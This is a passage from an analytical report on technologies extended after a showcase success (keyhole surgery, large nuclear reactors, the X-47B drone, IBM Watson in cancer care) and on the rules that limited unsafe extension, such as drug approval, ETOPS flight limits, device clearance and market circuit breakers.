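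The main danger was to the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, the short branch that connects the gallbladder to the bile duct, and leave the bile duct itself intact. Working from a flat screen, at an unfamiliar angle and unable to feel the tissue, surgeons sometimes mistook the bile duct for the cystic duct. A patient whose bile duct has been cut may need major reconstructive surgery and can suffer lasting liver damage.

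The pioneers had developed their technique for removing gallbladders over many operations. According to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a 2026 review, most of the surgeons who followed them took a one- to three-day course, without structured supervision, then went home and operated independently. Beginners were now performing the same operation that had succeeded when experts did it.

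The same review puts the rate of bile duct injury below 0.2 per cent for open surgery and between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent in reports from individual hospitals in the early 1990s. Those reports are a poor guide to the average, because hospitals that publish their results may differ from those that don't. The review also mentions a statewide audit in which bile duct repairs nearly tripled between 1988 and 1992, but some of that increase came from surgeons doing more operations.

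Studies of whole populations suggest a smaller rise. A study of gallbladder removals across Western Australia from 1988 to 1994 found that keyhole surgery carried about 1.8 times the odds of a serious injury to the bile ducts, blood vessels or bowel than open surgery did, after adjusting for differences between patients. In the United States, the surgeon David Flum and his colleagues found bile duct injuries in 0.5 per cent of 1.57 million gallbladder removals among Medicare patients between 1992 and 1999. The injured patients were nearly three times as likely to die during follow-up. *Current Scenario of Postcholecystectomy Bile Leak and Bile Duct Injury*, from a hospital in Nepal, gives typical risks of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for keyhole surgery and 0.2 to 0.3 per cent for open surgery. At those rates, the 600,000 keyhole operations American surgeons were performing each year would have caused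 1,200 to 1,800 more injuries than open surgery on the same patients.

The rate of bile duct injuries fell as surgeons gained practice. Moore and Bennett followed 55 American surgeons through 8,839 keyhole operations and estimated that the risk of an injury was 1.7 per cent in a surgeon's first operation and 0.17 per cent in the fiftieth. *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Schmidt, Ezer and Antal, 1997) reported 17 injuries at a Hungarian hospital over four and a half years, two of which led to fatal complications. The overall rate was 0.68 per cent, but it was down to 0.14 per cent by the last period. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate in large studies at between 0.08 and 0.3 per cent. That is about the same as the rate was for open surgery, although the injuries from keyhole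 surgery tend to be more severe.

The stakes of each operation stayed similar, but more people had one. In Maryland the rate of gallbladder removal rose by 28 per cent after keyhole surgery arrived, presumably because people who would previously have lived with their gallstones now chose surgery. The chance of dying per operation fell by a third, but total deaths did not. The same arithmetic applies to guided bombs, but the extra gallbladder patients chose the risk, and most of them got relief from their symptoms.

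Surgeons have since repeated part of this history with robots. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023) found that robotic gallbladder removal among Medicare patients increased 37-fold between 2010 and 2019. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair were more common with the robot than with ordinary keyhole surgery (0.7 per cent versus 0.2 per cent), while overall complication rates were similar. The case for accepting a learning period is weaker this time, because robots are replacing an operation that is already safe and spares patients the long cut.

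### Nuclear power

The American submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, and three years later it passed beneath the North Pole. A reactor suits a submarine because it needs no air and rarely needs new fuel. A navy will pay a great deal for those advantages, while a power company mostly cares about the price of electricity. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* describes the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania as a land-based application of the Nautilus technology. The plant started up in 1957 and worked, but its electricity cost several times as much as electricity from coal.

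The submarine was not enough to persuade power companies to order many reactors in the late 1950s. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count only 15 orders from 1955 to 1962, mainly for small prototypes. The naval programme probably influenced which kind of reactor companies eventually bought, the light-water type, more than when they bought it.

The price of one plant changed their minds. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. Montgomery and Quirk put this at $132 per kilowatt of capacity. Two slightly earlier plants had cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt even after a government subsidy, and coal plants cost between $110 and $160. Before Oyster Creek was built, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told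 President Johnson that it was an "economic breakthrough". But according to a history published by the NRC, the AEC's successor as regulator, General Electric expected to lose money on the contract and hoped that it would stimulate the market. The showcase price therefore reflected how much General Electric wanted customers and was poor evidence of what a reactor cost.

Westinghouse, its main rival, soon offered similar contracts. Both companies stopped offering them in mid-1966, after 13 or 14 plants. They had probably lost about $1 billion between them, though Montgomery and Quirk call the plant-by-plant estimates "educated guesses". By then power companies were willing to order reactors without a fixed price. They bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, and the nuclear share of the generating capacity they ordered rose from 17 to 49 per cent. Philip Sporn, a retired utility executive,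 called this the "great bandwagon market".

Reactor designs also grew from 500 to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts during the late 1960s, while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that about 45 utilities had already ordered or built nuclear plants by then.

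Such a rush looks like an information cascade, since each company could see the others' orders but nobody knew what a large plant would cost. But it continued despite more bad news than a cascade should withstand. By January 1971, the expected cost of the plants that utilities had ordered in 1966 without a fixed price had risen from $122 to $188 per kilowatt. Orders fell to eight in 1969 but climbed to 38 in 1972.

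Montgomery and Quirk offer a more sympathetic explanation. Coal plants were also getting more expensive, by 15 per cent or more a year at the end of the fixed-price period. Reactors protected utilities against rising coal prices and helped them avoid disputes about air pollution. The reasons Westinghouse gave for its overruns, such as a jump in labour costs, mostly arose after 1966, so the manufacturers had no secret knowledge. Demand for electricity was growing at about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in a decade, so the utilities had to order new plants of some kind. These are good reasons for buying some reactors, but they do not explain why so many utilities were confident about units five times as large as any with an operating record.

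That confidence was expensive. A 1986 government study, which Gillespie and colleagues summarise, compared utilities' expected costs when construction began with their final costs, in inflation-adjusted dollars per kilowatt.

| Construction began | Plants | Estimate at start | Final cost | Final cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
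| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

The study left out at least 26 unfinished plants, including some of the slowest to build. Estimates were far too low even late in construction. When the plants begun in 1970–71 were three-quarters done, utilities estimated the final cost at $982, but they ended up paying $1,407.

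The 1986 study found that larger reactors cost less per kilowatt only if they took no longer to build. They were expected to be cheaper because many of a plant's costs do not depend on how much power it produces, and with construction time held constant, a reactor 25 per cent larger did cost 12 per cent less per kilowatt. But it also took 18 per cent longer to build, and that delay raised costs by 22 per cent. The larger reactor therefore cost about 7 per cent more per kilowatt (0.88 × 1.22 ≈ 1.07), an effect nobody could have seen in the older, smaller plants.

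Experts still disagree about how much of the overrun was the industry's own fault. Montgomery and Quirk blame most of it before 1970 on shortages of labour, equipment and licensing staff, and most of it afterwards on stricter rules and legal challenges. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4* attributes the early trouble mainly to the attempt to expand very quickly from a small base. About half of the utilities that built reactors built only one, so they could not apply what they had learned to a second. Utilities that managed their own construction paid roughly 35 per cent less.

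The two explanations are connected, because some of the later rules that made reactors more expensive responded to hazards that the rapid growth in reactor size had created. After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, and a larger core produces more of it. Manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that if the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel could break through the containment, which regulators had until then treated as the last line of defence. The AEC ran small-scale tests of emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971, and about 90 per cent of the water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests imitated a real accident poorly, but they still cast doubt on the calculations behind dozens of reactors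 that the AEC had already approved.

The fears about safety proved mostly wrong in the United States. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 destroyed a large reactor, but the containment held, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. American reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity and have done far less harm to health than coal. But they did not turn out to be cheap, which was the main promise used to sell them. By December 1976, according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, 60 American reactors were complete and another 146 were under construction or on order. Utilities later cancelled many of the unfinished reactors, along with all nine plants they ordered between 1975 and 2000.

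### The X-47B drone

In July 2013 the experimental X-47B aircraft landed on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush with no pilot aboard or at remote controls. Landing on a carrier is among the hardest things naval pilots do. The magazine Aerospace America reports that the X-47B made seven carrier landings that year, each within seven centimetres of its target. That count excludes an approach in July when the aircraft detected a fault in a navigation computer and flew to an airfield on land instead, as its designers intended.

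When the drone succeeded, the Navy had already been working since 2011 on a follow-on that would gather intelligence and strike targets. In February 2016 it announced that it would instead build a tanker, later named the MQ-25, to refuel piloted fighters. The tanker would also carry some surveillance equipment.

Critics blamed a lack of money, or what they saw as a bad choice about how to spend it. POGO (2018), an American watchdog group, noted that the Pentagon had spent $1.4 billion on the X-47B and then ended the programme for lack of funds, which two former officials called "strategic malpractice of the highest order". Stealth is expensive, and the Navy expected to save about $1 billion in development by choosing the tanker. The Pentagon was also short of fighters and wanted money to buy more.

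Another explanation is that the technology was not ready for combat. A drone landing on a carrier receives the ship's exact position, but on a strike mission it would face an enemy that hides and jams signals. A Pentagon official told Aerospace America that strike missions would require extensive advances in autonomous flight and machine learning, and that the X-47B was a test aircraft with flight systems at least ten years old. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Chronicle of the Salty Dogs* also says that the X-47B's core technologies might still be some way from supporting autonomous combat.

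The Navy and Congress also wanted different aircraft. Congressional leaders pushed for a stealthy drone that could attack well-defended targets, while the Navy preferred a cheaper one for watching less dangerous areas. In 2015 the GAO reported that questions about the drone's mission had delayed the programme. A more cynical explanation is that naval aviators did not want a drone to take over their work, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. A tanker suited pilots better than a rival strike aircraft would have, but it was also useful, because the Navy was using 20 to 30 per cent of its main carrier fighters to refuel other aircraft.

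Of these explanations, cost and weak support within the Navy best fit the dates. The Pentagon weakened the drone's combat requirements in December 2012, and observers widely saw this as a way to cut costs. The X-47B first landed on a carrier seven months later, too late to have caused the retreat. The landing did not reverse it either. In April 2014, the Navy's draft request to manufacturers still emphasised low cost and quick delivery and gave less weight to combat in defended airspace. Doubts about the technology probably contributed to the retreat, because they made a modest drone easier to justify.

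The Navy's argument for building a tanker first had some merit. Its chief, Admiral John Richardson, wanted an unmanned aircraft with a legitimate job on carriers so that the service could learn to operate one, and a mistake with a tanker is less likely to kill the wrong people. But the choice also left the Navy without a long-range strike drone. China had an anti-ship missile with a range of 1,850 kilometres, while the Navy's main fighter could strike only about 930 kilometres from its carrier without refuelling. Supporters thought that a drone based on the X-47B could reach more than 2,780. One of them, Gary Roughead, a former Navy chief who had joined the board of the X-47B's maker, Northrop Grumman, warned that a new aircraft takes eight to ten years to develop, so building the tanker first would delay a strike drone for many years. According to The National Interest's *X-47B UCLASS Stealth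 Drone*, some members of Congress later urged the Navy to return to the idea.

The results held up as far as anyone tested them. The X-47B refuelled in flight in 2015, and in 2021 a test aircraft for the tanker programme became the first drone to refuel another aircraft. No one knows whether a carrier drone of that generation could have fought well.

### IBM's Watson

In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, beat the two most famous champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* and won $1 million. It searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and pressed the buzzer when its confidence score was high enough. The quiz suited this method because every clue had a short answer that the organisers already knew, and IBM's researchers found that about 95 per cent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Mistakes also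 did little damage. Watson's best-known error, naming Toronto when the category was US cities, cost it $947.

IBM turned to medicine almost at once. It set up a health division and spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, which clearly went beyond any earlier trend. Hospitals were interested too. In 2012, MD Anderson, a leading cancer centre in Houston, began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017), the system was meant to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients so that doctors could advise on care and match patients with clinical trials.

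A cancer patient's record is much harder to use than a quiz clue because it contains abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. Watson's quiz answers were easy to check because each clue had a known answer, but sometimes nobody knows the best treatment for a patient. If the advice is bad, the patient may die, and the doctor may not find out for years that the advice was wrong.

MD Anderson abandoned the project after spending $62.1 million. The project shows poor management more clearly than bad medical advice. The university's auditors found that the centre had skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). They explicitly declined to judge Watson's scientific basis or abilities, although people often cite the audit as proof that it could not do the job. They noted that doctors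 were not using Watson with patients, and that it did not work with the records system the hospital had since adopted.

The better evidence concerns a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York. In 2018 the health news outlet STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the system on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. For one hypothetical patient with severe bleeding, it recommended a drug that can make bleeding worse. STAT found no report of harm to an actual patient.

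Independent hospitals mostly measured how often Watson agreed with their own specialists. Agreement was 93 per cent for breast cancer at a hospital in India and 49 per cent for colon cancer at one in South Korea. Even the high figure is weak evidence that Watson helped, because a system that always agreed with the specialists would add nothing to their decisions. Where Watson disagreed, finding out whether it was right would have required comparing how patients fared with and without it, and no large trial did so.

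IBM counted about 230 hospitals and health organisations using its cancer products in 2018, so Watson did spread for a time. In 2022 IBM sold most of the health division's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The business is now called Merative. Much of what IBM sold came from companies it had bought, so the price is a poor guide to the value of the cancer adviser, which IBM had already stopped selling.

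### Comparing the four

| | Results held up | Results did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread widely** | Keyhole gallbladder surgery, after an early rise in injuries | Large nuclear reactors, whose costs far exceeded estimates |
| **Did not spread, or soon retreated** | X-47B, in landing and refuelling (strike untested) | Watson in cancer care |

Each cell has one case by design, and all four are well known, so we can't use the table to estimate how often showcase successes spread or how often the results hold up. The cases also differ in so many ways that we can't determine from them which conditions matter. The comparisons below are ideas to test on other technologies.

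Support inside the institution best fits the differences between the cases. Surgeons wanted keyhole surgery for their patients and their practices. Nuclear power had the backing of the AEC, a committee of Congress, two large manufacturers and many utility executives. The X-47B's keenest supporters were in Congress, in research institutes and at its manufacturer, while the Navy's leaders had other uses for the money. At MD Anderson, Watson depended heavily on one project leader, Lynda Chin, and on IBM, and doctors elsewhere had little reason to keep a product that often told them what they already knew. But enthusiastic support is no evidence that a technology will work, as the case of nuclear reactors shows.

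How closely the new task resembled the old one is a better guide to whether a success could be repeated. An experienced keyhole surgeon and a beginner were removing the same organ for the same disease, so the beginner could eventually match the expert. Watson's two tasks shared little except that both involved questions in English. Resemblance is harder to judge for the reactors, because a 1,000-megawatt plant looks like a 200-megawatt plant and works by the same physics. But the plants differed in important ways, in construction time and in the heat they produced after shutdown, and the utilities had little experience of either at the larger size.

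Quick feedback lets people correct such mistakes before making many of them. A bile duct injury usually becomes apparent within days or weeks, while a utility that ordered a reactor in 1967 might not know its final cost until the mid-1970s. But even in surgery, individual surgeons could learn little from their own results. At an injury rate of 0.5 per cent, a surgeon who removes 50 gallbladders a year will cause one injury every four years on average, and could easily go several years without any and conclude that the technique was safe. Only records from thousands of operations revealed the rise in injuries. Feedback on cancer treatment is slower still, which is one reason hospitals measured Watson's agreement with doctors instead of its effect on patients.

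It also mattered who paid for cost overruns. General Electric and Westinghouse absorbed the overruns on their fixed-price plants, and they stopped offering fixed prices within about three years. Utilities kept ordering reactors for almost another decade. They were regulated monopolies that could usually pass higher costs on to their customers, and because regulators set their profits as a return on investment, a more expensive plant could increase the profit they were allowed to earn. Montgomery and Quirk consider this a sensible division of risk, since a manufacturer would have charged a large premium to guarantee the price. But it also gave utilities less reason to worry about past overruns when deciding whether to build another reactor.

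## Which rules and procedures have limited unsafe extension?

Utilities that could pass the cost of their reactors on to customers had little reason to slow down. In other fields, regulators, stock exchanges, hospitals and legislatures have set up rules and procedures to limit unsafe extension, and some have worked much better than others.

To say that a safety rule or procedure worked, we need evidence of three things. People with money or influence must have been pushing to go ahead, because a rule that nobody wants to break hasn't been tested. The rule must have reduced harm, which we usually check by comparing places or periods with and without it. And somebody must have assessed its drawbacks, including the benefits that people missed while they waited. Those missed benefits are easy to neglect because a patient who dies before a good drug arrives looks like anyone else who died of the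 disease, whereas a patient injured by a bad drug can sue.

### Approval before sale

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist. The law then required evidence of safety, but a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed all the applications, so a drug could reach the market because a reviewer missed the deadline.

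Kelsey judged the evidence inadequate and asked for more. Much of it was anecdotes and testimonials from doctors Merrell employed. Tests on rats seemed to show a wide margin of safety, but nobody had checked that the rats absorbed the drug. Merrell's representative complained about the delay, and the company kept sending material it considered proof. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in long-term users and began asking whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to severe birth defects. It eventually harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

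US regulators faced real pressure to approve thalidomide, and the evidence that withholding approval reduced harm is unusually good. West Germany, with less than a third of the US population, had several thousand affected births. If Americans had taken the drug as freely, the US would probably have had more than 10,000. Even without approval, the drug reached about 20,000 American patients, because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials. At least 17 American children were born with defects.

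Nobody at the FDA had to foresee birth defects to delay thalidomide's approval, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and had not done so. The Cato Institute (2024) calls Kelsey's heroism a myth because the delay came from waiting for more information. That is a fair description of the delay, and WETA agrees that she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe, but this strengthens the case for requiring companies to show safety.

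The near miss helped a pending bill through Congress, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The 1962 law required substantial evidence that a new drug worked for its stated use, as well as evidence of safety, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. It also required the FDA's explicit approval, where previously a drug could be approved if the FDA simply didn't respond. When the FDA applied the new standard to drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found about a third of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for those drugs and risking their side effects without benefit, sometimes in place of a treatment that worked.

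The main objection to the 1962 law is that delaying new drugs can also kill people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 after it, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962, that other countries had seen a similar fall, and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Other economists and doctors estimated that beta-blockers, heart drugs that Europeans could get years earlier, could have saved thousands of American lives a year. But one of those drugs, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

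This argument is hard to settle because the regulator has to decide without knowing how likely a hidden defect is or how many people it would kill. Suppose a new drug has a 5 per cent chance of a defect that would kill 5,000 people, and another year of tests would reveal it. If the drug is sound, it will save 300 lives a year. On average, the extra year would prevent 250 deaths from the defect (0.05 × 5,000), but 285 people would die for lack of the drug (0.95 × 300), so the regulator should approve it now. If the defect would kill 10,000 people, the extra year would prevent 500 deaths, and the regulator should wait. Since 1992 the FDA has partly avoided this choice by approving some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, on condition that the company finishes its trials.

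### Longer flights in stages

Aviation regulators have used this kind of conditional permission more systematically. If one engine of a twin-engined airliner fails over an ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore required such aircraft to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an adequate airport, calculated at their speed on one engine. Jet engines became far more reliable than the engines in use when the FAA made this rule, and airlines pressed for permission to fly twin-engined airliners across the Atlantic.

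The FAA let them go further one step at a time. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes the requirements:

| Permitted time from an airport | First allowed | Highest engine shutdown rate, per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | None specified | No minimum experience |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | A year with that aircraft and engine |
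| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | A year of flights at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific only | 0.02 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |

The shutdown rate covered every aircraft of that type worldwide, on any route. The type normally needed at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA would consider it, so the evidence came from many ordinary flights. In 2007 the FAA opened even more distant routes to twin-engine aircraft, with a shutdown-rate limit of 0.01.

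A simplified calculation shows how the stages fit together. If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both on one flight is roughly

(2 × T × r) × (D × r)

where T is the length of the flight in hours, r is the shutdown rate per engine-hour and D is the time in hours to the nearest airport. The left-hand bracket is the chance that either engine fails, and the other is the chance that the remaining engine then fails before landing. For an eight-hour flight, the 120-minute standard gives about one double failure in 12.5 million flights, and the 180-minute standard gives one in 52 million. Aircraft could fly half as far again from an airport, and the risk still fell by about three-quarters, because the shutdown rate enters the formula twice. Had the FAA allowed 180 minutes at the old shutdown rate, the risk would have risen to one in about 8 million.

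Engine failures are not always independent. In August 2001 a twin-engined airliner lost both engines over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak its crew had not recognised, and it glided to a landing in the Azores. More reliable engines would not have helped. The FAA's requirements therefore go beyond shutdown rates. Airlines must take precautions when they work on both engines of one aircraft, so that a mechanic does not make the same mistake on each. They must also carry enough fuel for a diversion and check the weather at the airports where an aircraft might have to land.

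The FAA can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw permission. Airlines worried that it would do so automatically whenever a fleet's engine shutdown rate exceeded the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown would put that fleet's rate at 0.014 for the next 12 months. The FAA replied that it would not revoke permission based on the rate alone and would look for a common cause.

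Long-distance flights by twin-engine airliners have a very good safety record. They grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell to less than half their 1980s level. Defense Daily calculated that at a rate of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a twin would lose one engine on about one in 6,200 eight-hour flights. No airliner is known to have crashed on such a route because both engines failed for unrelated reasons. The FAA had once thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, and it credits the improvement partly to manufacturers and airlines working to stay below its limits. Engines would probably have improved anyway, though perhaps not as fast.

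The main drawback of the limits was extra fuel and time. Until they rose, airlines had to fly twin-engine aircraft on longer routes or use aircraft with three or four engines. The 2007 rule was cheap, at an estimated $20.9 million over 16 years. But it also applied some of the same requirements to larger aircraft, and their operators objected that 35 years of safe flights had shown it to be unnecessary.

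### Medical devices and the chain of resemblance

American law also lets makers of medical devices proceed in small steps, with a much weaker check on each. Under a 1976 law, a company can usually sell a new device without a clinical trial if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have reached the market the same way. If each new version of a part is 2 per cent larger than the last, then after 30 versions the part is 81 per cent larger than the original (1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.81), although no reviewer accepted a change of more than 2 per cent.

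The best-known failure is the ASR, an artificial hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. Its metal ball turned in a metal cup, and in many patients the surfaces shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. The FDA cleared the total hip replacement version in 2005 without a clinical trial. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 earlier devices over five decades. Some of these were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

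DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Around one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. National registries in Australia and Britain, which record what happens to each implant, provided much of the evidence. Under the 1976 law, older kinds of high-risk device could be cleared by resemblance only temporarily, until the FDA required full evidence. The FDA did not require it for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

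Defenders of the system argue that requiring a trial for every new syringe or catheter would delay useful products for little gain. Critics often cite a count of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009, in which 80 of 113 devices had been cleared by resemblance. That share doesn't show that a cleared device is more dangerous than an approved one, because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year and fully approves only a few dozen. Clearance by resemblance is reasonable for devices whose failures are mild or easy to reverse, but it barely limited the use of a hip implant that a surgeon has to cut out of the bone.

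The twin-engine rules required new measurements at each step, so an airline seeking 180-minute approval needed a record at 120 minutes. DePuy only had to show that its device was similar to earlier ones.

### Automatic halts

People may have only seconds to act in a market crash, whereas a drug reviewer can take months, so exchanges decide in advance when to stop trading. They use circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. The Brady Commission recommended such rules after the crash of October 1987, because markets had stopped anyway during the crash through what it called "chaos and system failure". A halt gives traders time to find out what is happening and buyers time to arrive.

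MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history of the American levels:

| Year | Falls that stop all share trading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones index (then 12% and 19%) | Never triggered |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 27 October 1997: a halt after a 4.5% fall, then closure after about 7% |
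| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | 6 May 2010: a fall of about 9% and no halt |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 index of large companies | Four halts in March 2020 |

The early rules set the triggers for trading halts in index points, so they became stricter as the index rose, without anyone deciding to tighten them. By October 1997, the percentage fall needed to trigger the first halt had already occurred on 11 days since 1945. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had run out when trading stopped that month. The halt may even have done harm, because traders knew a further fall would close the market for the day, which gave them a reason to sell quickly when it reopened.

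Economists call this a magnet effect because the limit draws prices towards it as they get close. The clearest example is China, which introduced market-wide trading halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent in January 2016. The halts closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended them.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American rules stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The third halt came one second after the market opened. More than 9,000 securities stopped on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. Prices fell further after each halt, and on 16 March they were down more than 12 per cent at their lowest, but they moved less erratically from second to second. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It also found no magnet effect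 at 7 per cent, partly because the index fell by 6 per cent on 11 March and rebounded before reaching the limit.

Exchanges and trading firms wrote that report about their own system, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry group, reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. But Investment Executive noted that the federation's study also found wider gaps between buying and selling prices after halts, which meant investors paid more to trade. The halts clearly took effect under pressure, since they didn't depend on anyone being willing to order them, but the evidence that they reduced harm is only moderate.

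### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

The 2010 crash, in which some shares briefly traded at a cent, led exchanges to add limits for individual shares. Under the system that began in 2013, nobody can trade a share outside a moving price band. For large companies, the band is usually 5 per cent either side of the share's recent average price. If the market for a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes. The band blocks absurd prices, while the pause still allows a large price move if there is a good reason for it.

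The SEC ran the system as a pilot for six years before making it permanent. Its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) reports that exchanges cancelled fewer trades, and that more than 90 per cent of the episodes in which a price reached the edge of its band ended within five seconds. The SEC's economists also found that extreme, short-lived volatility was lower than under the simpler halts of 2010 to 2013. Another study found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares, but it covered a period when the system often started the day from inaccurate prices.

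The worst day of the pilot was Monday 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening. The New York Stock Exchange partly relied on people to open trading, and by 9.35 it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies. For the others, the published index still used Friday's closing prices. The index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent, while a large fund that tracks the same companies fell by 7.8 per cent, according to an SEC staff analysis reposted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Because the market-wide halt required a 7 per cent fall in the index, it was not triggered.

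The bands on individual securities had the opposite problem. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that they caused 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Dealers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this safely when many of the shares had not opened for trading and trading in the funds kept pausing. The pauses were supposed to help prices recover, but they blocked one of the ways that happens. Even so, 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

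The ICI, which represents fund companies, and the heads of two exchanges blamed flaws in the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. In 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that a paused security could not trade anywhere until its main exchange had held an auction to find a fair price. Markets have had fewer problems of this kind since, including during the turmoil of February 2018.

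A price band that is too wide lets people trade at mistaken prices, while one that is too narrow keeps prices from adjusting to real news. When the exchanges proposed narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the trading day, they estimated, based on their own data, that the number of pauses in ordinary shares could quadruple, but they expected traders to adapt. The SEC approved the change and asked the exchanges to check afterwards whether traders had.

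Exchanges are now trying to set price limits before they extend trading hours. They were due to start overnight trading in American shares late on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Fewer people trade at night, so one large order can move a price much further. The exchanges proposed to start with temporary price bands of 20 per cent, collect data, and then design permanent ones, according to SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) confirms that limit for the New York exchange. The bands are loose for low-priced shares, because the proposal would let any share that closed at $1 or more move by at least $3. A $5 share could fall 60 per cent overnight without going past its limit.

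### Controls inside the firm

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, is meant to stop bad orders before they reach the market, whereas price bands limit the damage afterwards. According to Mondaq's summary, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that catch erroneous or duplicate orders and orders above preset credit and capital limits. The broker chooses and maintains these controls, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

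The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's forgotten program sent millions of orders in August 2012. Knight had limits, but it had not linked the account that received the unwanted shares to the automatic controls on its total exposure, according to Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error*. Knight had also reviewed its controls, but in a way that would not reveal a missing one. Compliance Week reports that the review mostly listed existing controls and checked that they functioned as intended, instead of asking how Knight's order system might go wrong.

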